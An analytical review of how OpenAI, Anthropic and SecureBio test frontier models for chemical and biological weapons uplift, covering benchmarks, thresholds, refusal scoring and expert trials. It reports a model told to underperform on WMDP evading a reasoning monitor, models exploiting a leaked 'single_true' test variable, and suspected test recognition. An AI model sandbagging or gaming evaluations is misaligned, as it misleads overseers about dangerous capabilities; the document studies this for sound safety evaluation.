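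The baseline would have to include what an attacker could do without chemical weapons. A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, 12 times as many. A model that led someone to switch from explosives to chemicals would increase the chance of a chemical attack, but not necessarily the expected number of deaths. The baseline would also have to assume that controls on materials stay in place. Otherwise, a test might count a well-written plan as a success even if the person could never carry it out.

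Chemistry tests could resemble the biological ones. A model could diagnose problems in harmless chemical procedures, and practising chemists could take the same test to provide a reference score. Trials with novices would be more relevant to CB-1 than trials with PhD chemists. Expert ratings would need more than two or three experts, so that one person's opinion would have less effect on the result.

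Some test material for chemistry already exists. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions released in 2024 by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic researchers, has 408 questions on chemical security and 1,273 on biology. In the same year, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tested models on more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, and several performed about as well as people with PhD-level training. These tests measure knowledge, so they would work better as early warnings than as final evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 400 questions from WMDP, but to study whether it could hide its ability when told to. When it was given that instruction, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Anthropic also tests organic chemistry, but reports the results among the model's scientific abilities instead of using them to judge the weapons thresholds.

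The main objection to a separate chemical threshold is that too many models might cross it. Many can already help with the ordinary chemistry used in medicine, farming and manufacturing. A threshold based on general chemical knowledge would catch nearly all of them, and strict filters would then obstruct many legitimate users. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored chemical risks but blocked only high-priority weapons content that had no significant legitimate use. For Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it added biology and chemistry filters that can pass a request to a weaker model. A developer can therefore tighten its chemical safeguards without a separate threshold, although chemical tests would help it decide how tight they should be.

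Governments have not settled on one approach either. The European Union's code of practice lists chemical weapons alongside biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In its June proposal for regulating AI developers, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, but would require tests for only four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research. It chose these because it considers their harms severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Under those rules, a developer could meet its testing and reporting duties without publishing any results on chemical weapons.

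## Tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

OpenAI relies heavily on four sets of questions about practical problems in a biological laboratory to decide whether a model has reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI suspects that one of a novice's main obstacles is learning laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A model that can explain why an expert's experiment failed might also help a beginner recover from failures that would otherwise end the project.

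### The four tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists who had PhDs or were close to finishing them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. The mean score of 36 virology experts was 22.1%, although SecureBio notes that the experts in its comparisons often answer only some of the questions. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

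ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research. The question-writers put glaring errors into common published protocols (written procedures for experiments) and described what happened in the laboratory as a result. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder because the right answer is no longer listed. It then gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their 80th-percentile score was 54%, and Astra scored 41.4%.

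OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, and covers every stage of making a biological threat. For some questions, people outside the field could find the answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right colleagues. For others, only people who have tried the protocol themselves would know the answer. The threshold is 80%, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common response to each question as the group's answer. OpenAI likewise scores the model on its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. Astra scored 63.3%, but it refused many of the questions.

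For the fourth test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with relevant PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question described a subtle or realistic mistake and its result. OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 other experts with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%.

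The table gives three versions of Astra's scores. OpenAI reports two of them, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as correct. The third excludes refusals and can be calculated from the other two.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
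| ProtocolQA, short-answer | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct when it compares Astra with the thresholds, which puts the model above three of the four. It concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change this.

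The glaring errors in common protocols that ProtocolQA tests should be easier to fix than the subtle errors in private protocols that TroubleshootingBench tests. The human experts did score higher on ProtocolQA, but Astra scored higher on TroubleshootingBench. Different experts took the two tests, which might explain the order of the human scores but not the order of Astra's. Troubleshooting doesn't seem to be a single ability that any reasonable set of questions would measure equally well. A developer would have judged Astra to be below expert level using only ProtocolQA, but far above it using only the VCT.

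### Questions the model refuses to answer

The choice of correction changes the result only for the tacit-knowledge test. Astra scored 63.3% on it, or 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, or 54 out of 60, so the model passes the threshold because of about 16 refused questions.

The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Random guessing would have added about four correct answers, for a total score of 70%. The claim that Astra is above the threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how well it would have done on the refused questions.

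OpenAI assumes that the model would have answered all 16 correctly. It describes the result as a conservative upper bound, which makes sense for a safety test, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. But the bound isn't quite strict, because OpenAI detects refusals with automated probes, and any refusal they missed would count as a wrong answer.

SecureBio leaves refusals out when it scores its own tests. Doing the same on the tacit-knowledge test would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This assumes the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which may be wrong because a model refuses questions that look dangerous, and these could be harder than average.

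Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model can answer 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it attempts everything, it scores 60%. If it refuses half of the hard questions, it gets 52.5 right on average out of the 75 it attempts. Its score is then too low if refusals count as wrong (52.5%), and too high if they are left out (70%) or count as correct (77.5%).

A later release gives some idea of which assumption is closer for Astra. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations. It has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions about biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 78.3% on the tacit-knowledge test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. That corresponds to 47 correct answers and 4 refusals, compared with Astra's 38 and 16.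 (Infobae gives slightly higher refusal rates than these counts imply, perhaps because OpenAI measured them over all 32 attempts.)

With 12 fewer refusals, the model got 9 more answers right. If its other answers stayed the same, it got 75% of the newly answered questions right, which is less than OpenAI's correction assumes and somewhat less than SecureBio's method would predict. GPT-Rosalind-6 was only one answer short of the threshold, and guessing on the four questions it left unanswered would supply one on average. Astra's underlying ability therefore seems to be at or slightly above 80%, but probably not at 90%. Sixty questions is a small sample, and a different set of the same kind could easily have moved the score by five points in either direction, so Astra seems about level with the experts on this test, not clearly better.

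Refusals also make it hard to track progress over time. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 69% on a set of tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions, possibly an earlier version of the same test. Astra's uncorrected score of 63.3% would make it look worse than that model from two years earlier. The corrected scores can instead exaggerate improvement. Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its scores mostly to the safety training behind these refusals. Regardless of its knowledge, a model that refused every question would score 0% uncorrected and 100% corrected.

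A helpful-only model would mostly avoid the problem. OpenAI used one in some of its tests for the Critical threshold but reported no helpful-only scores for the High tests. Their absence makes little difference to Astra's classification, since OpenAI treats it as High anyway. It would matter more for a weaker model whose classification was in doubt.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test could be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be getting close, and it is considering retiring both. Astra passed these two tests and the VCT, but failed ProtocolQA. If OpenAI retired both tests, only the VCT and ProtocolQA results would remain, and the decision would depend much more on laboratory studies and expert judgment.

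A test can be nearly saturated even when the best uncorrected score is 48%, because ambiguous questions or disputed answers can keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. On the tacit-knowledge test, the experts' most common answer differed from the official one on about 12 of the 60 questions. The experts may have been wrong about all 12, but if the official answer was wrong or debatable for some of them, even a model with perfect knowledge would lose marks.

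A test can also stop being useful for a decision before it is saturated. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-6 models that OpenAI tested in September, scored 49.1% on the VCT, 18 points above the threshold. Luna and Astra both pass easily, so the test can't help OpenAI decide which of them is High, though it can still rank Luna below Astra.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, or close copies of them, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI has never published the tacit-knowledge questions, and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't available online. ProtocolQA is probably the most vulnerable to contamination of OpenAI's own three tests, since it uses well-known published procedures. If memory were the main reason for Astra's high scores, we would expect ProtocolQA to be among its best results, but it is the only test Astra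 failed.

A model might also find the right answers from how the questions are written, without understanding the virology. SecureBio made a second version of the VCT that is more resistant to such shortcuts. Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new one, so shortcuts probably didn't help it much, assuming the two versions are otherwise equally difficult.

SecureBio's other results for Astra were less impressive. On its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Astra scored 65.9%, about the same as the 66.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from June. On World-Class Biology, which covers very specialised knowledge, OpenAI first reported 61.6% for Astra and 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It later corrected Astra's score to 59.2% because SecureBio had let Astra, but not the other models, search the web. Without web search, Astra scored more than eight points below the older model.

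According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests. Those scores were hard to match, but an eight-point fall is still surprising in a more capable successor. SecureBio excludes refusals, so the two models may have answered different sets of questions. Astra may also know less about some obscure subjects.

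Results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, are similarly mixed. Mowshowitz writes that its scores on OpenAI's High tests "regressed slightly". But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives it about 61% on both versions of the VCT, roughly three points more than its predecessor. It also did slightly better on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and specialised knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same on the VCT. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks VCT results. The top VCT score has therefore risen considerably in a year, but little in the past few months.

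GPT-6.2 Astra may have recognised the tests and held back, as Mowshowitz suspects, but we would also expect small falls on some tests and small gains on others if the tests were near their limit. Differences in refusals seem less likely to explain the VCT results. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and the four in its chart all scored between about 59% and 62% when refusals were excluded.

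### From an expert's answers to a novice's success

OpenAI defines High by what a novice can do, but no novice takes part in any of these tests. On the three tests with a threshold at the 80th percentile, a model passes if it scores higher than about four in five of the experts. That is a demanding standard for an adviser, but a rough one. Only two or three of the 12 people who took TroubleshootingBench can have scored above its 80th percentile, so a different 12 might have produced quite a different threshold. The larger problem is that a novice may still fail with good advice.

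Before a model sees a test question, an expert has noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them precisely. A novice might notice the problem several steps too late, or leave out the detail that explains it. The novice then has to recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. Astra did not give a fully correct answer to 44% of the virology questions, and a beginner would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

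A written test of tacit knowledge can include only what somebody has managed to put into words, such as an undocumented trick or the usual cause of a particular failure, and not the steady hand or sense of timing that comes with practice. These tests therefore cover the part of tacit knowledge that a chatbot could pass on most easily. A laboratory trial with beginners did find a gap between models' test scores and what people achieved with the models' help.

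In other ways, the tests may underestimate the help a model can give. The test questions allow no follow-up, whereas a user can describe what happened after following the advice and send another photograph. The VCT also gives no credit for an answer that misses one true statement out of ten, even if the rest of the advice would have solved the problem.

The tests don't directly measure uplift either, because that would require knowing how well novices do with the tools of 2021. The question-writers partly compensate by asking things that are hard to look up. The tacit-knowledge questions are deliberately obscure to outsiders, and TakeoverBench describes the VCT's questions as difficult to answer through web searches. A model that can answer such questions offers some help that a search engine doesn't, but the tests can't show whether that help is enough to turn many failed projects into successful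 ones.

### Why developers still use these tests

These tests are appealing largely because they are fast. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, in time for OpenAI to act on them before the release on 17 November. A study that recruits beginners, trains them and follows their laboratory work could not be done in four days. A developer can also give the same questions to every version of a model, including versions that differ only in their safeguards, and compare the results with those of models from years earlier.

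These tests can also let a developer skip harder ones. OpenAI didn't run the separate tests for Critical on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests and OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. The inference is reasonable for a model that is weaker than its predecessor on all four tests, though it could be wrong, because designing a new agent requires different abilities from fixing a failed experiment. Skipping the harder tests also leaves more time for studying stronger models.

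The case for acting on a model's high score is precautionary. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, and said it would put protections in place while it continued to invest in laboratory studies with novices. If the tests raise a false alarm, the main harm is that legitimate biologists run into more refusals, which OpenAI can reduce by giving approved organisations a more permissive model such as GPT-Rosalind-6. Missing a real danger could do far more harm. This is a good reason to act on a high score, but it does not show that the model has given novices the ability to make a weapon.

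A low score is evidence of low ability only if the model was trying. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the WMDP questions and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative. But it weakens the case for using these tests to rule out danger, because a model that hid its ability would also score low.

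OpenAI has begun trying tests that are closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation by Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated work on three harmless organisms, with no human guidance after the start. The work included operating instruments, handling samples and recovering from its own mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements in the new model, whereas OpenAI's own question sets had shown a slight decline. The simulation assumed a well-equipped laboratory that few novices could use, so it is more relevant to a model working alone than to one advising a beginner. OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for the simulation.

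## Tests for designing new biological agents

Troubleshooting tests have answer keys because the causes of the failures are already known. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 mainly concern weapons that don't exist yet, so there is no answer key, and nobody can responsibly build such a weapon to find out whether a model's design would work. These thresholds also involve much rarer expertise. Thousands of biologists could advise a novice on a failed experiment, but the specialists whom a CB-2 model would replace number only in the hundreds, judging by Anthropic's examples. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than most virologists on troubleshooting, but that is weak evidence that it could replace one of these specialists.

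OpenAI thinks the bottlenecks to reaching its Critical threshold include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. Its tests measure one part of design, predicting how a change to a biological molecule will affect what the molecule does. Someone who predicts this well needs fewer attempts in the laboratory. Anthropic relies more on having experts use the model for an open-ended project and other experts grade the results. OpenAI's method produces a precise score for a narrow skill, while Anthropic's covers more of the work but depends on the graders' opinions.

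### OpenAI's four prediction tasks

All four tasks use harmless stand-ins, and the correct answers come from real experiments. Three of the tasks are new and use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the results.

The oldest task comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. It concerns AAV, a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with measurements of how well each one packages DNA, and has to rank 1,100 others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. A simple method using ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins, scores 0.288.

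The second task uses 411 variants of a well-studied human protein, SHP2, each with a single change. The model is given laboratory results for about half the variants and predicts the rest. Some variants are surprisingly active, so a model should need real understanding to do well. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain.

The third task uses data from academic researchers, who measured how well surface proteins from three bat coronaviruses could get a virus, disabled so that it could not reproduce, into cells with receptors from 35 mammals. The model predicts and ranks results that OpenAI held back.

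The fourth test tracks how viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside small loops of DNA over 30 days. At each stage, the model is given the mutations so far and assigns probabilities to possible next mutations. It is scored by negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave a low probability to a mutation that then appeared, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
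|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging by AAV shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| Function of SHP2 variants | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

Astra failed all four tests, and refusals don't seem to be the reason, since the helpful-only version did about as well. Astra clearly improved on its predecessor only on SHP2. The gap on the evolution task is larger than it looks because the scale is logarithmic. If the score is an average of natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would give the mutations that occurred a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000, while the helpful-only model gave them about 1 in 290,000.

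OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three new tasks, it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution task, it also considered a statistical baseline built from mutations that recur in similar experiments. The AAV threshold came from "internal and external expert guidance". Most of the High thresholds are scores that scientists achieved when they took the test, but for these tasks experts judged what score would be worrying. Nobody has shown that a leading protein designer would score 0.60 on the SHP2 task, and OpenAI doesn't report how much the experts disagreed.

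On most of the tasks, the exact threshold doesn't yet affect which models pass. OpenAI could lower the coronavirus threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 and Astra would still fail. But if it lowered the AAV threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass, and it's hard to see what evidence would show that 0.60 is the right threshold rather than 0.50.

As with the troubleshooting tests, failure is more informative than success. A model that can't reliably predict the effect of one change to a well-studied protein probably can't predict the combined effect of many changes to an obscure one. Even if it could, it would need an idea worth pursuing, and none of the four tasks measures whether it can come up with one. The tasks also don't cover the other route to Critical, in which a model does all the work without a human.

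SecureBio's outside testing of Astra showed more progress than OpenAI's tasks did. In one test, models independently rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. The helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance on six such tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power. So Astra was better than Sol at computational biology in general, even though its predictions were barely better on two of the three tasks for which OpenAI gives both models' scores.

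### The two tests that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI also gave Astra two older tests for the last time. In one, the model saw five similar proteins designed to bind to the same place on a target and had to identify which ones actually did. Only one protein in each set bound there, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. The threshold was 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of OpenAI's own specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%.

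OpenAI then read the transcripts and found that some intermediate versions of its models had worked out how many proteins were correct from a variable in the test software whose name contained "single_true". This leak is serious because it raises the chance of guessing correctly from about 3% to 20%. Five proteins allow 31 possible answers if at least one is correct, but only five if exactly one is. A model with no knowledge of proteins could therefore get two-thirds of the way to the threshold by guessing.

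The leak evidently didn't help Astra, which scored zero. The score is also odd because a more capable model shouldn't do worse than its predecessor on a good test of design. Such a result looks reassuring, and without the transcripts OpenAI might have had less reason to question it.

The other retired test had 550 tasks, in which the model designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to particular proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and set the threshold at winning 90% of the comparisons. Astra won 11.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 13.7%. Other AI models judged which design was better, and nobody made the DNA to check, so a model could have improved its score by learning the judges' mistakes. OpenAI decided to focus instead on tests based on laboratory measurements.

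### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It placed Mythos 5 near the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It still restricted the biology abilities of the public version. The decision was Anthropic's closest so far, and one of the first since it reworded the threshold the month before.

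The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise run with Frontier Design, an outside firm. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

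Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better, because if both groups were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. But the result would be surprising if specialists had kept a large advantage.

A bigger problem is that no team worked without the model. Writing a plan in two days may depend mostly on wide reading and clear organisation, so specialists may never have had much of an advantage for the model to offset.

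The graders also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That is a large time saving, but a team might still need the specialist.

In a second exercise, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios on paper. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. All five teams chose the same general class of agent, which fits other reviewers' complaints that the model had few original ideas.

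Anthropic's two automated tasks came from Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences and their scores, without an explanation of what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of this group for design and the 90th for prediction.

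The other was a version of the AAV task. Anthropic provided no labelled examples and asked whether each of 1,000 altered shells would assemble. It counts a result as notable if a model, by reasoning alone, beats a simple use of ESM-2, and every model it has tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards does so. OpenAI treats ESM-2 as a starting point and sets its threshold at about twice ESM-2's score. Models therefore pass Anthropic's version and fail OpenAI's, so passing a design test means little on its own. The companies don't necessarily disagree about the danger, since Anthropic describes its task as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

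Anthropic was more impressed by how Mythos 5 handled misleading data. Earlier models did worse with training data from a different type of AAV than without it, while Mythos 5's performance stayed steady. Anthropic saw this as a sign of better scientific judgment and listed it among the strongest evidence for CB-2, along with the rice exercise and the views of experts who had probed the model. Several of those experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

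Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold because of two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Its strategic judgment was also poor, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but followed it anyway. Anthropic also gave less weight to strong test results because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and getting the best science out of them takes considerable skill.

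These seem to be good reasons to think that Mythos 5 couldn't replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it didn't make new weapons more likely. Anthropic believes the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and "materially increase their chances of success". CB-2, read strictly, doesn't count this kind of uplift. Anthropic judged the overall risk from new weapons to be low, though higher than for any previous model and very uncertain.

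### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic sounded more definite in September, when it determined that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. The new model improved modestly on Mythos 5 but kept its weaknesses, and Anthropic identified two more weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's findings, an error that only someone who knew the field would notice. It also gave unreliable estimates with too much confidence and produced laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

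The rice exercise had slightly different results the second time. Two specialist teams scored marginally higher than three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design concluded that generalists can make up for most of their lack of expertise with the model's help, while specialists keep a small advantage because they notice technical details. For example, specialists spotted a trade-off the model had not mentioned between several resistance genes.

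The evidence that had worried Anthropic most in June therefore still held in September, at least for this task. The evidence that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold came mainly from experts who tried to plan attacks with it. None of them has yet given any Claude model the top rating for uplift. The biology reviewers who examined both models thought Mythos 5.1 was no better than Mythos 5, and some thought it was worse. Anthropic also asked its STEM fellows to try designing a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible.

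Anthropic said its confidence in this finding was modestly reduced because most of the participants had used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The company suspects that the earlier version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released model. If so, the exercises underestimated the released model, which is a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the main results. A team of phage experts wrote the report with the highest overall rating, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.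 Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but still poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic again decided the model was below CB-2.

A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is evidence that the model can't replace a specialist only if a leading specialist would score higher after 16 hours without the model. If the specialist would also score 3, the score mostly reflects a hard task or strict graders. Most participants (13 of 16 in the phage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Their answers add little to the graders' estimate, because work that normally takes 15 days won't fit into two.

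Scores on well-defined design tasks are still rising. On a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for the new model and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, and doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses it.

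### How far outsiders can check the judgment

On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but the way it reached that decision is easier to criticise. The model had already passed Anthropic's first benchmark on the RNA task and its only one on the AAV task, so the automated tests did not support that decision. Anthropic relied instead on a small number of people's opinions of the model's ideas and judgment. For instance, three chemists rated the model, and five biologists took part in the rice exercise.

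Outsiders can't check those opinions because Anthropic publishes only the ratings and a short summary of what the experts thought. It has a good reason to keep the transcripts secret, since they contain plans for mass killing, but readers can't assess a statement that a plan had significant gaps without seeing the plan. OpenAI's tests are easier to dispute, because anyone can argue that a threshold should be 0.50 instead of 0.60 and see what would follow.

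Anthropic justifies relying on people by arguing that automated tests are "necessary but not sufficient". The tests are short and designed to bring out particular abilities, so they can miss the difficulties of real research and the effect of general improvements in a model. This argument is persuasive up to a point, because replacing a specialist largely means exercising judgment on problems nobody has defined in advance, and experts can notice failures that a test designer didn't foresee. For example, an automated test that only checked whether citations were real would have missed the way Mythos 5.1 misreported them.

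But the results of a test with people also depend on how well those people use the model. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A team of the kind CB-2 describes would have millions of dollars and perhaps months to learn to use a model well, whereas participants in the rice exercise had 16 hours. The exercises could therefore understate what a serious attacker would achieve. They could also overstate it, because a plan that graders rate highly may fail in the laboratory, and Anthropic can't test the designs.

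More participants would reduce the effect of any one person's skill or generosity. Anthropic has moved in this direction, with 16 participants in each of the two scenarios for Mythos 5.2, compared with five two-person teams in September. Larger exercises don't make the results easier for outsiders to check, and they are slow to organise when new models arrive every couple of months. New automated tests would be quicker, but Anthropic used the same two for CB-2 in September as in June. OpenAI introduced three new ones over the same summer.

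The standard limits on the RNA task may also well have held the model back. Anthropic allowed it two hours of tool use and a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A million tokens of output cost $40 at Mythos 5.2's list price. People had two to three hours for the task, which would cost $300 to $450 if a qualified person costs $150 an hour, or around ten times as much. Cost may not be the right comparison, since nobody can write 750,000 words in three hours. Still, when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied reports from eight earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, although the earlier reports could explain some of the improvement. A higher score probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because Anthropic already accepts that the model matches top human performers on this task.

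A more serious problem is that Anthropic published no outside opinion on whether the evidence as a whole supported its conclusion about CB-2, although Frontier Design did give its own interpretation of the rice exercise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the next model before release, but testing a model is different from reviewing the developer's decision about it. SecureBio publishes its own reports on OpenAI's models, so readers can at least compare two accounts of the same model.

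An outside body could go further if Anthropic let it read the transcripts, question the staff and say publicly whether it agreed, without revealing dangerous details. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that little of the necessary infrastructure exists, and that governments and companies might have to improvise if a model reached a dangerous level in biology.

Even a well-informed reviewer would need to know what result counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI's numbers are rough, but they make it clear whether a future model that scores 0.76 on the coronavirus task has passed. Anthropic could make a comparable commitment before its next exercise, for example to treat CB-2 as crossed if generalists match specialists in several fields and graders rate the generalists' plans as feasible as those of leading specialists working without the model. That would require a group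 without the model. Neither of the rice exercises had one, although the chemistry trial of Mythos 5 included an internet-only group.

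## Trials in which people plan or work at a computer

Researchers can measure uplift only if some participants work without the model. They usually give everyone the same task, choose at random who may use the model, and compare the results. Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so participants write plans, answer hard biology questions or solve design problems at a computer. Results have ranged from no measurable help to a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer, partly because some trials used better models and partly because researchers measured different things.

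### The first trials

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and RAND chose at random which ones could also use a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work and reports that the difference in viability between the two groups' plans was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

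A trial with 15 teams, seven in one group and eight in the other, has at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is about one and a half standard deviations or more. A benefit of that size would put the average team with a model ahead of about 93% of the teams without one. RAND's result is decent evidence that the models of summer 2023 didn't transform this kind of planning, but they may have helped moderately.

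OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most mild uplift, which wasn't statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. (The main text of Gupta and colleagues' paper says that OpenAI had no control group, but a table in the same paper describes a randomised trial.) Without a correction, a researcher who checks 20 measures at the usual 5% level should expect one false positive even if the model gives no uplift. The Bonferroni correction, which both OpenAI and Amazon used, divides the 5% by the number of measures, so with 20 measures each has to be significant at the 0.25% level.

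GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so these trials can't tell us much about current models.

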